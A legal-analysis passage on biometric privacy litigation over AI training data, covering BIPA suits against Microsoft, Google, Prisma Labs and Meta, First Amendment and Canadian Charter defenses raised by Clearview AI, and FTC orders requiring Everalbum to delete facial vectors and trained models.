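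In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022), Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington reviewed how two people had used the dataset in February 2019. Benjamin Skrainka, a contractor who downloaded it in Washington state, wanted pictures for testing a face recognition product that Microsoft was thinking of buying. He found the pictures too low in quality and too unlike passport photographs. Samira Samadi, an intern in New York, was studying how people judge whether two faces match. She needed several pictures of the same person and gave up on the dataset after looking through it for about half an hour. Neither was interested in IBM's measurements or knew that the pictures included people from Illinois.

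The plaintiffs' best link to Illinois was the possibility that Microsoft's cloud service had split Samadi's copy into encrypted pieces and stored some of them in a Chicago data center. Robart thought this would not matter even if it had happened, because section 15(b) regulates obtaining biometric data, not storing it in encrypted form afterwards. He also stressed that other companies had collected the photographs and measured the faces. He ruled for Microsoft without a trial, and for Amazon the same day. Amazon had told the court that three of its scientists evaluated the dataset and that it downloaded the data only in Washington and Georgia, according to Biometric Update's *Similar arguments to have biometric data privacy suits thrown out*. The law firm Willkie (2022) noted that neither company went on to use the dataset.

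According to the Microsoft ruling, Skrainka cropped faces out of some pictures before running Microsoft's own face recognition software on them. That would have been a new scan by Microsoft rather than a copy of IBM's measurements, so it could matter more in another case. The plaintiffs do not seem to have relied on it, and it probably happened outside Illinois.

### The same dataset at Google

In *Vance et al v. Google LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Google asked for dismissal before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over evidence. Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed in March 2024 that the complaint contained nothing to suggest that Google had done anything in Illinois. The plaintiffs, Vance and Janecyk, had argued that Google failed to notify them there. Freeman answered that Google owed them notice only if the act applied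 to its conduct, which was what they had to establish. They admitted that they could hardly add more facts without discovery.

Judges rarely dismiss BIPA class actions this early for lack of a connection to Illinois, because that question usually depends on evidence. Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* reports only one earlier dismissal on that ground at this stage.

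Freeman let the two men rewrite their complaint. At a hearing that October, she warned them that the case was over if "nothing important with the dataset happened in Illinois", according to Courthouse News. But on December 5 she let the consent claim continue, as Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024) reported. She found that the new allegations were enough to infer a sufficient connection to Illinois. Google can still win, as Microsoft did, if the evidence does not support those allegations.

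The judge dismissed the claim under section 15(c), BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that Google had argued that using the data to train an algorithm was not the kind of profit the section covers. Clearview lost a similar argument because its customers pay to search the face data itself. A developer who sells only the trained model is in a better position than Clearview.

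The territorial rule is also a strong defense for developers of image models. Suppose a company in California copies a Chicago woman's portrait from a server in Virginia, computes a facial vector to check who is in its data, and trains the model in Iowa. Under Robart's reasoning, her address is the only link to Illinois. Even if the company has thousands of paying users in Chicago, it can argue that their subscriptions are unrelated to her scan. Clearview could not easily argue that, because its Illinois customers were searching the vectors.

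The woman's best answer is that software can scan a face anywhere, so a rule that depends on where the computers are lets companies choose whether the act applies to them. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach* that the injury is losing control over one's biometric data, and she loses that control in Illinois, where she lives. The argument is reasonable, but most judges have treated residence as not enough without some dealing between the company and the person. The legislature could broaden the act's reach. Companies would then argue that the US Constitution limits one state's power to regulate business in others, a point that Microsoft raised and Robart did not need to decide.

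### Tyrone Brantley and LAION-5B

Prisma Labs, a California company, makes Lensa, a phone app that turns selfies into drawn portraits called Magic Avatars. The feature runs on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI trained with LAION-5B. A German non-profit compiled LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion web addresses of pictures with their captions.

Tyrone Brantley had never uploaded a picture to Lensa. He sued Prisma because he and others had posted many pictures of him on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Tinder and a dating app called BLK. He argued that it was "virtually certain" that some of them were in LAION-5B. To win, he needed every link in this chain:

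1. Someone had posted a picture of him on a page that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had copied.
2. LAION had chosen that picture for its list.
3. Prisma, and not only Stability AI, had used the picture.
4. Someone had scanned the face in it.

On August 6, 2024, Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Brantley v. Prisma Labs, Inc.* He found nothing in the complaint to support the first three steps in Brantley's argument. Brantley had not alleged that any picture of him went online between September 2021 and January 2022, the relevant months. LAION had taken only about a tenth of the images in Common Crawl. The complaint suggested at most that Prisma was using software that someone else had trained on LAION's list. Without a picture of himself in the dataset, Brantley had no concrete injury, which federal courts require.

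The point about a tenth is weaker than it looks. If LAION had drawn a random tenth of the archive, someone with 20 pictures in the archive would have had an 88% chance of at least one being on LAION's list, and someone with 50 a chance above 99%. The main gap was that Brantley gave no reason to think the archive had copied any of his pictures. Pictures on Tinder or Snapchat are usually behind a login, where a general web crawler cannot reach them.

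Brantley had made his allegation "on information and belief", meaning that he suspected it but could not yet support it. Judges accept this when only the defendant has the facts. Alonso did not accept it, and refused to order discovery on the question, because LAION-5B is public and anyone can search it with free tools. Prisma had searched for Brantley's name and found nothing. Alonso compared him to a South Carolina taxpayer who sued after hackers broke into the state's tax records but could not show that the hackers had taken hers.

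Alonso also held that an Illinois court lacked personal jurisdiction over Prisma in this dispute, which is the power to hear a case against an outside company. Prisma had advertised nationwide and taken in $40 million from Lensa by April 2023, but Brantley could not point to any marketing aimed at Illinois. A plaintiff can avoid this problem by suing where the company is based, as Vance and Janecyk did with Microsoft and Google, but BIPA's territorial limit applies in every court.

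Brantley did not file a new complaint, and the case ended that September, according to Law360's *Judge Dismisses ‘Magic Avatars’ AI Biometric Data Case* (2024). Prisma's lawyers at Dechert (2024) wrote that the proposed class, everyone in Illinois who had ever had a photo of themselves uploaded to the internet, was the largest ever proposed under BIPA. A state court would not have required the same kind of injury, but Brantley would still have had to prove that someone used his picture and find a court with jurisdiction over Prisma.

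### The users' case and the DALL-E claim

People who did use Lensa could easily show that Prisma had their pictures. In a separate case, Jack Flora and others claimed that Prisma had taken their facial geometry from uploaded selfies and trained its model on it. Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs* lists claims under all five of BIPA's duties. The plaintiffs relied heavily on the December 2022 privacy policy, which they considered vague about what the app collected. Prisma stated that it deleted face data within 24 hours of making the portraits. Knowing Machines doubts that this is possible if a model has learned from the pictures, but this objection applies only if Prisma trained on them.

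No judge decided these claims. Flora had agreed to private arbitration when he signed up for the app, so a federal judge in California sent the case there in August 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lensa AI Art App Maker Wins Privacy Suit’s Shift to Arbitration* (2023). The two Prisma cases failed because users who can prove that the company has their pictures have probably signed away their right to a public trial, while people who never signed up usually cannot prove that the company has theirs.

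*P.M. v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2023, was mostly about wiretapping and hacking laws. A group of Illinois plaintiffs also alleged that OpenAI had trained its image generator DALL-E on scraped pictures of faces and collected the geometry of those faces, and that DALL-E could not exist without that geometry, according to Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*. They might have struggled to prove that DALL-E needed the geometry, because developers can train such models without facial vectors. All 16 plaintiffs dropped the suit that September but reserved the right to refile, as Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023) reported.

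### Meta, NameTag and Muse Image

The most direct test so far began on September 4, 2026, when residents of Illinois and California sued Meta in federal court in Chicago. A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* describes the plaintiffs as two parents and their children. Their lawyers at Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) say Meta used pictures from Facebook and Instagram to develop two kinds of technology.

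NameTag, which Meta had not released, is face recognition software for the company's smart glasses. According to the complaint, it could turn the faces the glasses capture into faceprints and compare them with faceprints made from people's Facebook and Instagram pictures. Emu and Muse Image are image generators. The plaintiffs claim that training them also created and stored biometric information about the people in the pictures, and that more can be extracted when users submit pictures with their prompts. They rely on BIPA's rules on consent and retention policies, and on California's privacy and publicity laws.

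The case is stronger for NameTag than for Emu and Muse Image. Training a face matcher normally means computing a vector for every face in the training set, so proof that a picture was used to train NameTag would come close to proving that the face in it was scanned. For Emu and Muse Image, the plaintiffs would also have to show that Meta measured faces during training or while preparing the data.

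In November, Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Law360, it argued that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photos. Prisma made the same argument, but it fits Meta's case less well. Alonso rejected Brantley's guess because the dataset was public and Brantley could have checked it. Nobody outside Meta can check which pictures Meta trained on, and judges allow plaintiffs in that situation to plead what they reasonably suspect. The plaintiffs still need grounds for their suspicion, and Meta's public statements about its training data are the obvious place to look. The territorial defense is also less promising for Meta than for Microsoft, because people in Illinois upload their pictures directly to Meta's services.

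Meta's other argument could end the case whatever it did with the pictures. Meta claims BIPA's exemption for financial institutions covered by the federal banking law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, because it has a financial services subsidiary. The argument depends on the wording of section 25, which also exempts "an affiliate of a financial institution that is subject to" the banking law. There are two ways to read it:

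- If "that is subject to" describes the financial institution, then every company in the same corporate group is exempt, including a parent that runs social networks.
- If the phrase describes the affiliate, then Meta itself has to be subject to the banking law, and owning a payments business is not enough.

The first reading fits the grammar better, because the phrase is right next to "financial institution". Meta can also cite *Cothron*, where the court followed clear wording despite a harsh result. The second reading better fits the exemption's purpose, which is to avoid regulating the same data twice. Federal banking rules protect customers' financial information, not photos on Instagram. Under Meta's reading, any company could escape BIPA by setting up a small payments subsidiary.

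Federal judges in Illinois have already applied the exemption to organizations other than banks. In 2022 they dismissed suits against universities, including Northwestern, because of the universities' role in student lending. Those universities were themselves subject to the banking law, so the rulings do not settle whether the exemption covers a parent company. Meta has settled BIPA cases over Facebook and, for $68.5 million, Instagram, which suggests that its lawyers did not then see the exemption as a sure defense. If the defense succeeds now, Google and Apple, which also handle payments, will presumably try it. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

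### Voices from public recordings

Several 2026 lawsuits over voiceprints raise the same problems about where the conduct took place and what the plaintiffs can prove. BLB&G (2026), a law firm that represents investors suing Meta, names Meta, Google and NVIDIA as the main targets.

*Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a complaint by Loevy & Loevy filed on May 12, claims that Meta took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech to build models such as Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a two-second sample. The seven plaintiffs are journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators who live in Illinois. They include Carol Marin, who spent five decades in broadcast news, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has recorded more than 200 audiobooks at her home studio in Chicago.

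The plaintiffs emphasize Illinois much more than those in the early Diversity in Faces complaints did. They allege that they made their recordings in the state and that Meta has a Chicago office and sells its smart glasses in local shops. They also note that Illinois and Texas were the only states Meta excluded from the launch of an AI feature that translates speech in videos. They call this an admission that Meta otherwise aims its voice products at Illinois. The argument helps them with personal jurisdiction but does less to show that Meta took their voiceprints in Illinois, and Meta can reply that it kept the feature out of the state to comply with the act.

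It may be easier to prove that Meta had a voiceprint than to prove that an image generator contains a face scan, because a model that copies a stranger's voice from two seconds of sound must extract something particular to that speaker. But extracting this from a new sample doesn't show what the model kept from Dorcus's audiobooks. The plaintiffs claim that their voiceprints are now "encoded in the parameters" of Meta's models, which is hard to test from outside because the weights contain no separate entry for each speaker.

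The plaintiffs also want the final judgment to require Meta to identify the sources of its voice data, although they need the same information to win.

### Proving whose picture a company used

A Clearview search result can provide the proof that these plaintiffs lack, because a picture appears in the results only if Clearview has computed a vector from it. Members of the public cannot search the database, but Californians have obtained their files on request, and a court can order Clearview to run a search. When David Mutnik filed the first Clearview case, he only believed that his face was in the database. Clearview's lawyers did not contest the point, so Alonso refused to treat the Clearview ruling as a precedent for Brantley.

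In 2025 an Illinois woman lost a case against the operator of a people-search website under the state's Right of Publicity Act, which concerns the commercial use of someone's identity. Bloomberg Law's *Accucom Wins Dismissal of Publicity Suit Over Lawyer Site Check* (2025) reports that the judge found no evidence that her details had ever appeared except in searches made to prepare the lawsuit. A similar finding would not have protected Clearview under BIPA, because the scan itself is the violation.

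The table compares the evidence that someone might have against Clearview with what she might have against the developer of a model.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What she still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A Clearview search result | The company has her picture and computed a vector from it | Little about the scan itself |
| A public dataset with web addresses | Her picture was on the list | That this company used it and that someone scanned her face |
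| A private training set | Nothing until the company hands it over | Everything |
| The finished model | If she is famous, that it probably learned from her pictures | That someone scanned her face |

For public datasets, the search tools that Alonso mentioned are a reasonable first step, but a search by name finds only pictures whose captions contain the name, and few of the pictures that researchers checked in CommonPool had such captions. Prisma's search for "Tyrone Brantley" found nothing, but that was weak evidence that his pictures were not in the dataset. It is better to search for the addresses of pages where she knows her pictures appeared, which is essentially how Vance and Janecyk could count theirs. She could also search for exact copies of pictures she owns, using a hash like PhotoDNA's. Finding pictures of her that she has never seen would require face matching across the whole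 dataset, which raises the consent problem again.

Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes a separate 2026 case on behalf of people whom strangers filmed with Meta's smart glasses. These bystanders have the least evidence to work with, because they have no account, no copy of the video and no web address to look up.

Discovery can fill these gaps, but only for plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss, and some of the evidence may no longer exist. Microsoft never established where Skrainka had kept his copy of the IBM dataset, because he shut down his virtual machines when his project ended. Under company policy, Microsoft deleted the files on Samadi's laptop within 180 days of the end of her internship. A developer that ran face matching on its training pictures once, to count celebrities or remove duplicates, may have kept equally little. It would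 help a plaintiff to request the logs and code from these data checks as well as the pictures, because only the checks are likely to have involved a scan.

Disclosure laws could help people before they sue. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary. If a summary names a public dataset, a person can search it. If it names only a website, she knows that the site was included but not whether her picture was, which is roughly the position Brantley was in. California also requires developers to say whether they cleaned or processed the data and for what purpose. That may be the most useful part of the summary for a BIPA claim, because an honest answer might reveal that the developer had run face matching.

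## Free speech and publicly posted photographs

A plaintiff who proves that a company scanned her face can still lose if the Constitution protects the scanning. Clearview has argued since 2020 that it does, because the photographs were already public. Three trial judges in Illinois and California have rejected this defense, each at an early stage of the case. A developer of image models could make a stronger version of the argument.

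### Clearview's defense

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, including laws that private people enforce by suing. Clearview AI's *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, which the company filed in the ACLU's case, makes the argument in four steps:

1. Choosing which search results to show people is speech. A federal court had held that Google's rankings were opinions with full constitutional protection, and Clearview makes similar choices.
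2. Restricting the raw material of speech restricts the speech. Illinois therefore cannot stop Clearview from collecting and analyzing the public photographs that its search results depend on.
3. BIPA restricts one kind of information because of its content. Nobody would object if Clearview hired a vast team of researchers to compare public photographs by eye, so the law penalizes only the efficient way of doing the same thing.
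4. Illinois cannot justify the restriction. People who post their pictures give up any privacy in them, and Clearview cannot get consent from people whose names it does not know.

Clearview relied mainly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 US Supreme Court case. Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in drug marketing, and said it was protecting doctors' privacy. The court struck the law down, holding that creating and sharing information is speech. Vermont's law still allowed drug companies to telephone doctors and ask what they prescribed, just as the Illinois act still allowed Clearview to compare photographs by hand.

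*Sorrell* helps Clearview less than it seems to. The court objected to a Vermont law that singled out drug companies' marketing while letting many others buy and use the same records. It suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified cases would have been easier to defend. BIPA is closer to that kind of law because it requires nearly every private company to get consent, regardless of what the company wants to say. Its exemptions for banks and government contractors are Clearview's best evidence that Illinois also favors some companies over others. *Sorrell* also involved prescription records that pharmacies already had, whereas Clearview creates the facial vectors itself.

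People who compare photographs by eye do not create a file that a computer can use to find the same face in billions of other pictures, which weakens the clever comparison with a team of researchers. Clearview's claim that people had published their own pictures is its weakest argument, because friends, employers and strangers posted many of the photographs in its database.

### Speech or conduct

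Judge Meyerson had to decide whether the First Amendment applied to Clearview's scanning and, if it did, how strictly to test the law, which courts call the level of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The law targets speech because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| Intermediate | The law is neutral about content, or regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally | An important interest and a burden on speech no greater than necessary |
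| None under the First Amendment | The law affects no speech | Only that the law is rational |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of level often decides the case.

The ACLU argued that capturing a faceprint is conduct. Vera Eidelman, one of its lawyers, compared it to burglary. The state can punish a burglar who steals documents even if he meant to publish them. She accepted that BIPA incidentally affects what Clearview can tell its customers afterwards, and so applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. A law passes that test if:

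- the government has the power to enact it;
- it furthers an important government interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it burdens speech no more than it needs to.

In August 2021 Meyerson partly agreed with Clearview, holding that faceprinting "involves expression and its predicates", meaning the steps that come before expression, and that these deserve some First Amendment protection. The EFF, which had filed a brief against Clearview, agreed with her on this point. It has long defended people's right to record police officers on duty, and that right would mean little if the First Amendment protected showing a video but not filming it.

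### Why she chose the intermediate test

Meyerson found BIPA content-neutral. According to Law Street Media, she reasoned that its exceptions for certain speakers did not seem to favor any viewpoint. Futterman and Hans (2020) had also argued, in *Brief of Amici Law Professors in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, that BIPA is not content-based and that privacy statutes commonly require consent.

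That reasoning is open to attack on appeal. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, which Clearview cited, that a law can be content-based even if it favors no viewpoint, as when it restricts all speech on one subject. A better reason for calling BIPA neutral is that it requires consent to scan a face regardless of what the company wants to communicate or whether the picture shows a protest or a wedding.

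The EFF also argued for intermediate scrutiny because Clearview makes faceprints for purely commercial purposes and the faceprints do not concern a public issue. *People v. Austin* (2019) supports this argument. In that case, the Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law against sharing other people's private sexual images, partly because such images are a private matter. Clearview could answer that catching criminals is a public matter, but its customers receive the results privately and use them in individual investigations.

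The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer and a First Amendment clinic at Duke University wrote a brief supporting Clearview. Volokh later conceded that it had not persuaded the judge. The ACLU replied in its *Plaintiffs' Surreply to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* that the lawsuit challenged the harvesting of private data, not the comparison of public pictures.

### Why consent was not too much to ask

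Meyerson said the state's interest was protecting people's privacy and security, and stressed how hard it is to help someone whose biometric data have leaked. She held that the consent requirement was "no greater than necessary" because it gives control back to the person who would be harmed. According to Biometric Update's *US judge rules biometric processing of public data not protected*, she also noted that sharing information publicly does not open it to any use a third party might want to make of it.

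The judge pointed out that Clearview could stay in business if it got people's consent. This understates the burden, because requiring consent effectively bans a scraped database. Willkie (2021) reports that she described one of Clearview's objections as essentially a claim to be "too big to comply". The number of times a company violated a law before anyone sued can hardly make the law unconstitutional.

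The ban probably still passes. A law can survive intermediate scrutiny even if a milder one would work, as long as it does not burden much more speech than its purpose requires. An opt-out form would have burdened Clearview less, but few people know they are in the database, so it would have left most of them unprotected. The ban also leaves Clearview free to search the web by name or caption and to publish any photograph it finds.

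### The federal ruling

In February 2022 Judge Coleman reached the same result in the federal class action. Clearview had described its work as collecting public photographs, creating vectors and comparing them with pictures from the police, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022). The plaintiffs replied that the vectors are not public, even if the pictures are. They also alleged that facial biometrics are especially dangerous because faces, unlike fingerprints, are easy to observe.

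internetcases' *Biometric privacy statute does not violate First Amendment* explains that Coleman treated building the database as a mixture of speech and other conduct and applied the *O'Brien* test directly. Meyerson took a slightly different route, reaching intermediate scrutiny by finding the law content-neutral. Coleman's approach may be safer on appeal because it relies less on the exemptions being harmless.

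Neither ruling came after a trial. The ACLU's case then settled. The class action settled too, but the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of that settlement in July 2026. If the parties do not reach a new settlement, Clearview can raise its free-speech defense again once both sides have presented evidence. That evidence could matter because the state's interest depends partly on how much harm face databases do, and Coleman had to accept the plaintiffs' account of that harm.

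No US appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects making facial vectors from public photographs. The Seventh Circuit's July ruling dealt only with the settlement.

### Renderos v. Clearview AI

The California case, *Renderos*, came closest to an appellate answer. California's "anti-SLAPP" law lets defendants ask for early dismissal of lawsuits that target speech on public issues. Clearview asked for dismissal under that law, and Judge Evelio Grillo of the Alameda County Superior Court refused in November 2022.

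Grillo divided Clearview's business into scraping, analyzing faces, maintaining the database and selling the results to the police. He saw nothing unlawful in the scraping, or in the selling as such, which he compared to selling cars and uniforms to the police. The lawsuit was about analyzing faces and maintaining the database, and he held that neither is speech. He cited Coleman's ruling in support, although she had found elements of speech in the process.

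Treating each step separately answers Clearview's argument that everything it handles is public. Lawfully copying a picture does not make it lawful for Clearview to create a vector from it, and neither does later selling the results to the police. Grillo also noted that the police might break the law if they built such a database themselves, but left that problem to the legislature.

The judge did not rule out strict scrutiny. He thought California had a compelling interest in enforcing its constitutional right to privacy, and said that if Clearview lost, it could then argue for a narrow order. Under this approach, the First Amendment may limit what a court can order even if it does not shield the company from liability.

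*Clearview AI can't use free-speech law to escape California biometric privacy suit* (Dinzeo, 2025) reports that an appeals court affirmed the trial judge's anti-SLAPP ruling in May 2025. Clearview had argued that giving information to the police helps the government deliberate. According to Bloomberg Law, the judges saw a commercial interest rather than a contribution to public discourse. But they decided only that the anti-SLAPP law did not apply, and their opinion is unpublished, so other California litigants generally cannot cite it as precedent.

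Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected* quotes Clearview's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, as pleased that, in his order, Grillo considered it lawful to collect public data. That also helps developers who scrape photographs and never analyze the faces in them.

### Two Canadian provinces

Canadian courts have considered the same defense under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Privacy regulators in Alberta and British Columbia had ordered Clearview to stop offering its service in those provinces and to try to stop collecting images of residents' faces. Both provinces require companies to get consent before collecting personal information, except information in a publication such as a magazine, book or newspaper. Clearview argued that this exception covers public websites.

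Clearview lost in British Columbia's supreme court in December 2024 and in its court of appeal in February 2026. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Justice Iyer (2026) held that the constitution allows a province to regulate a company that no longer does business there. Clearview had warned that the province's law would then apply to anyone who copied one photograph of one resident. Iyer answered that the case concerned systematic collection on a vast scale, and that the location of servers matters much less than it did 20 years ago. The judge who ruled for Microsoft and Amazon in the BIPA cases had given server location far more weight.

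The court did not decide whether the consent rule violated freedom of expression. Clearview had raised the Charter only as a reason to read the exception broadly, and Iyer held that judges use the Charter that way only if the wording is ambiguous, and that this wording was clear. Social media did not fit the exception's list because users create most of the content.

In Alberta, Clearview attacked the consent rule directly, and Justice Feasby partly agreed with it in May 2025. The long extracts in Sookman (2025), in *Privacy, Internet scraping and Canadian privacy law*, show how he got there:

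1. **Expression.** A bot that copies web pages expresses nothing on its own, but the Charter may protect the copying when it is part of a process that conveys meaning. The Supreme Court of Canada had already extended protection to possessing expressive material.
2. **Purpose.** Clearview conceded that giving people control over their information is a pressing goal and that a consent rule serves it.
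3. **Breadth.** The rule applied equally to Google, which would have needed consent from everyone whose picture it indexed. Albertans rely on search engines to express themselves and find information, and people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts.
4. **Balance.** The harm to ordinary search engines outweighed the benefit of the rule.

The regulator had replied that website owners can opt out of Google's index but not out of Clearview's. Feasby agreed that the companies differed in this way but thought the difference irrelevant, because the rule required Google to get consent anyway.

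Feasby struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so "publication" now means anything someone intentionally made public. Clearview still lost because Alberta's law also requires a reasonable purpose for collecting personal information, and he upheld the regulator's finding that Clearview had none. He kept the order in force and told Clearview to report on its compliance within 50 days, according to Canadian Lawyer. The province's court of appeal scheduled a hearing for October 9, 2026, according to OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021).

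Courts in British Columbia and Alberta read nearly identical exceptions in the same narrow way. On that reading, the regulator won in British Columbia, but the Alberta court found the exception unconstitutional. The outcomes differed because Clearview made different arguments in the two cases.

Feasby's objection does not apply to BIPA, because ordinary search engines such as Google can index every public photograph of an Illinois resident without computing a facial vector. But BIPA has no reasonable-purpose test, so if an American court struck down its consent rule for public photographs, no other provision would replace it.

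### The stronger argument for image models

Clearview shows customers existing photographs. People use image generators to make new pictures for art, satire and advertising, so a rule about training data affects expression more directly than a rule about face searches. The training pictures are raw material for speech, much like the prescription records in *Sorrell*. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, published a commentary, *ACLU v. Clearview AI*, that also compares Meyerson's protection for the "predicates" of expression with using AI to make images of people.

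A rule requiring consent from everyone in a training photograph would also be a heavier burden than BIPA. A developer who could not get consent would have to leave out about a quarter of a dataset like CommonPool, and its model would probably draw people badly. If the rule applied to copying in general, it would also cover web archives, researchers and search engines, which was Feasby's objection in Alberta.

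The state's interest to be weighed against free speech would be weaker in a case about an image generator. A facial vector helps a company find a woman in every other picture it holds, but an image generator usually cannot produce her likeness if her picture appeared in the training data only a few times. Illinois could still argue that she should control the use of her own picture, but that interest is broader and vaguer than preventing strangers from identifying her. Meyerson's reasoning about leaked biometric data would hardly apply.

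BIPA excludes photographs, but a First Amendment problem would arise if a court decided that any numbers software computes from a picture with a face in it are a "scan of face geometry". Judges prefer to avoid readings that raise serious constitutional doubts, so developers can use the First Amendment to argue for a narrow definition of that phrase even if no judge ever strikes down part of the act.

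Canadian lawyers drew similar conclusions from the Alberta ruling. Sookman thinks its reasoning strongly suggests that companies may collect public personal information to train AI, as long as people would consider the purpose reasonable. Dentons is more cautious and warns that scrapers may still fail the reasonable-purpose test. That test seems easier for an image generator to pass than for Clearview, though perhaps not for one used mostly to make pictures of real people.

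Copyright law raises the separate question of whether copying photographs for training is fair use. That question concerns the rights of the copyright owner, usually the photographer, rather than those of the person pictured.

### Rules that aim at identification or likeness

The free-speech argument is much weaker against a rule that applies only when a company identifies a private person or reproduces her likeness. A developer can train an image generator without computing facial vectors, so requiring consent to compute them restricts almost none of the developer's expression. Newspapers also have to obey generally applicable laws, even when compliance makes reporting more expensive.

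| Consent needed before | What else the rule might restrict | The person's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a facial vector | Research and journalism that use face matching | Not being found or named by strangers |
| Training on any photograph of a person | Most large image datasets, and web copying if the rule is broad | Control over a picture that may have no visible effect on the model |
| Offering to draw a particular private person | Satire or commentary about that person | Not appearing in pictures that never happened |

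BIPA corresponds to the first row, but even there the Clearview rulings do not settle every case. The act has no exemption for journalists or researchers. A university team in Chicago might run face matching on a public dataset to find out whose photographs a company trained on, and publish the results. The team would not be selling anything, and its subject is a matter of public debate, so neither of the EFF's reasons for a lenient test would apply. A court could hold that applying BIPA to the team is unconstitutional and still apply the act to Clearview.

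The third row comes closest to the harm people fear from image generators, but a rule against drawing someone regulates a picture because of what it shows, so it is easier to challenge as content-based than BIPA is. Courts have handled this by looking at what the maker added. Grillo cited *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup*, a California Supreme Court case about an artist who sold T-shirts with drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect literal depictions of the comedians but can protect a work that transforms a likeness into something new.

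On that test, Stable Diffusion's near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's profile photograph would probably not be protected from a publicity claim, but a satirical picture of a politician in an invented scene probably would be. A realistic invented photograph of an ordinary woman is a harder case, because the scene is new but the likeness is still literal. Her claim would be stronger if someone made the picture to sell a product or passed it off as real.

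Grillo also wrote that nobody has a First Amendment right to take someone else's photograph or likeness and use it for a profit-making business. Read literally, that would cover a company that trains a commercial model on scraped portraits. But he was writing about a business that analyzes faces and sells the results, and in the same order he found nothing unlawful in scraping photographs.

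## Deleting data, facial vectors and trained models

A company that loses its arguments on consent, proof and free speech may owe damages, but it still has the photographs and whatever it made from them. A court or regulator can choose from five measures to address this, ranging from deleting files to destroying a model. The main American examples of destroying a model come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. It brought cases against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, and Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain.

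| Measure | Example | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the photographs | Everalbum, for people who closed their accounts | Use vectors and models it has already made from them |
| Delete the facial vectors | Everalbum; Clearview's settlement with the ACLU | Compute them again from any photographs it keeps |
| Block a person from results | Clearview's opt-out form | Keep her photographs |
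| Restrict customers or uses | Clearview's ban on private customers; Rite Aid's five-year ban | Keep the software |
| Destroy the trained model | Everalbum; Rite Aid | Train a new model on other data |

A judge who wants a company to delete its data, facial vectors and trained models has to order each deletion. BIPA requires companies to destroy biometric data eventually, but it has no rule about destroying models. Section 20 lets a judge grant an injunction, which could include an order to destroy a model, though no judge appears to have issued one under the act.

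### The Ever photo app

According to the FTC's complaint, about 12 million people had installed Ever. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature that grouped pictures by face and switched it on for everyone, with no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition, and in April 2019 it asked everyone else. About a quarter of the 300,000 people who answered said no.

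The company also extracted millions of faces from users' photographs and combined them with public datasets to train its own face recognition software. It did this four times, using IP addresses to guess where people lived.

| Training set | Users whose faces Everalbum left out | What it did with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2017 | None because of location | Discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | Those in the United States or European Union | Discarded it after testing |
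| June 2018 | Those in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union | Submitted it to a US government accuracy test |
| August 2019 | Those who had not agreed to face recognition | Used it in Ever and sold it to businesses under the name Paravision |

*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) concluded that Everalbum had taken greater care with people in the three states that had biometric laws and had deceived people elsewhere.

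The FTC relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It accused Everalbum of breaking its promises that face recognition ran only if users turned it on and that closing an account deleted its photographs. It did not treat training on the pictures without consent as illegal in itself. A company that scrapes strangers' photographs has usually promised them nothing, so the FTC would probably have to show that the scraping was unfair, which requires proof of substantial injury.

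Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it had to delete:

- within 30 days, the photographs and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts;
- within 90 days, the facial vectors of users who had not expressly agreed to them;
- within 90 days, every model or algorithm it had developed even partly from Ever users' biometric information.

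Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The exception for people who had agreed applied to vectors but not to models, so Everalbum had to delete even the 2019 software. Those users' agreement to have their albums sorted did not cover helping to build a commercial product.

The FTC's order also defines biometric information to include ordinary images of an identifiable person, which BIPA excludes. If Everalbum had trained an image generator on users' portraits without computing any facial vectors, it would have had to destroy the generator too.

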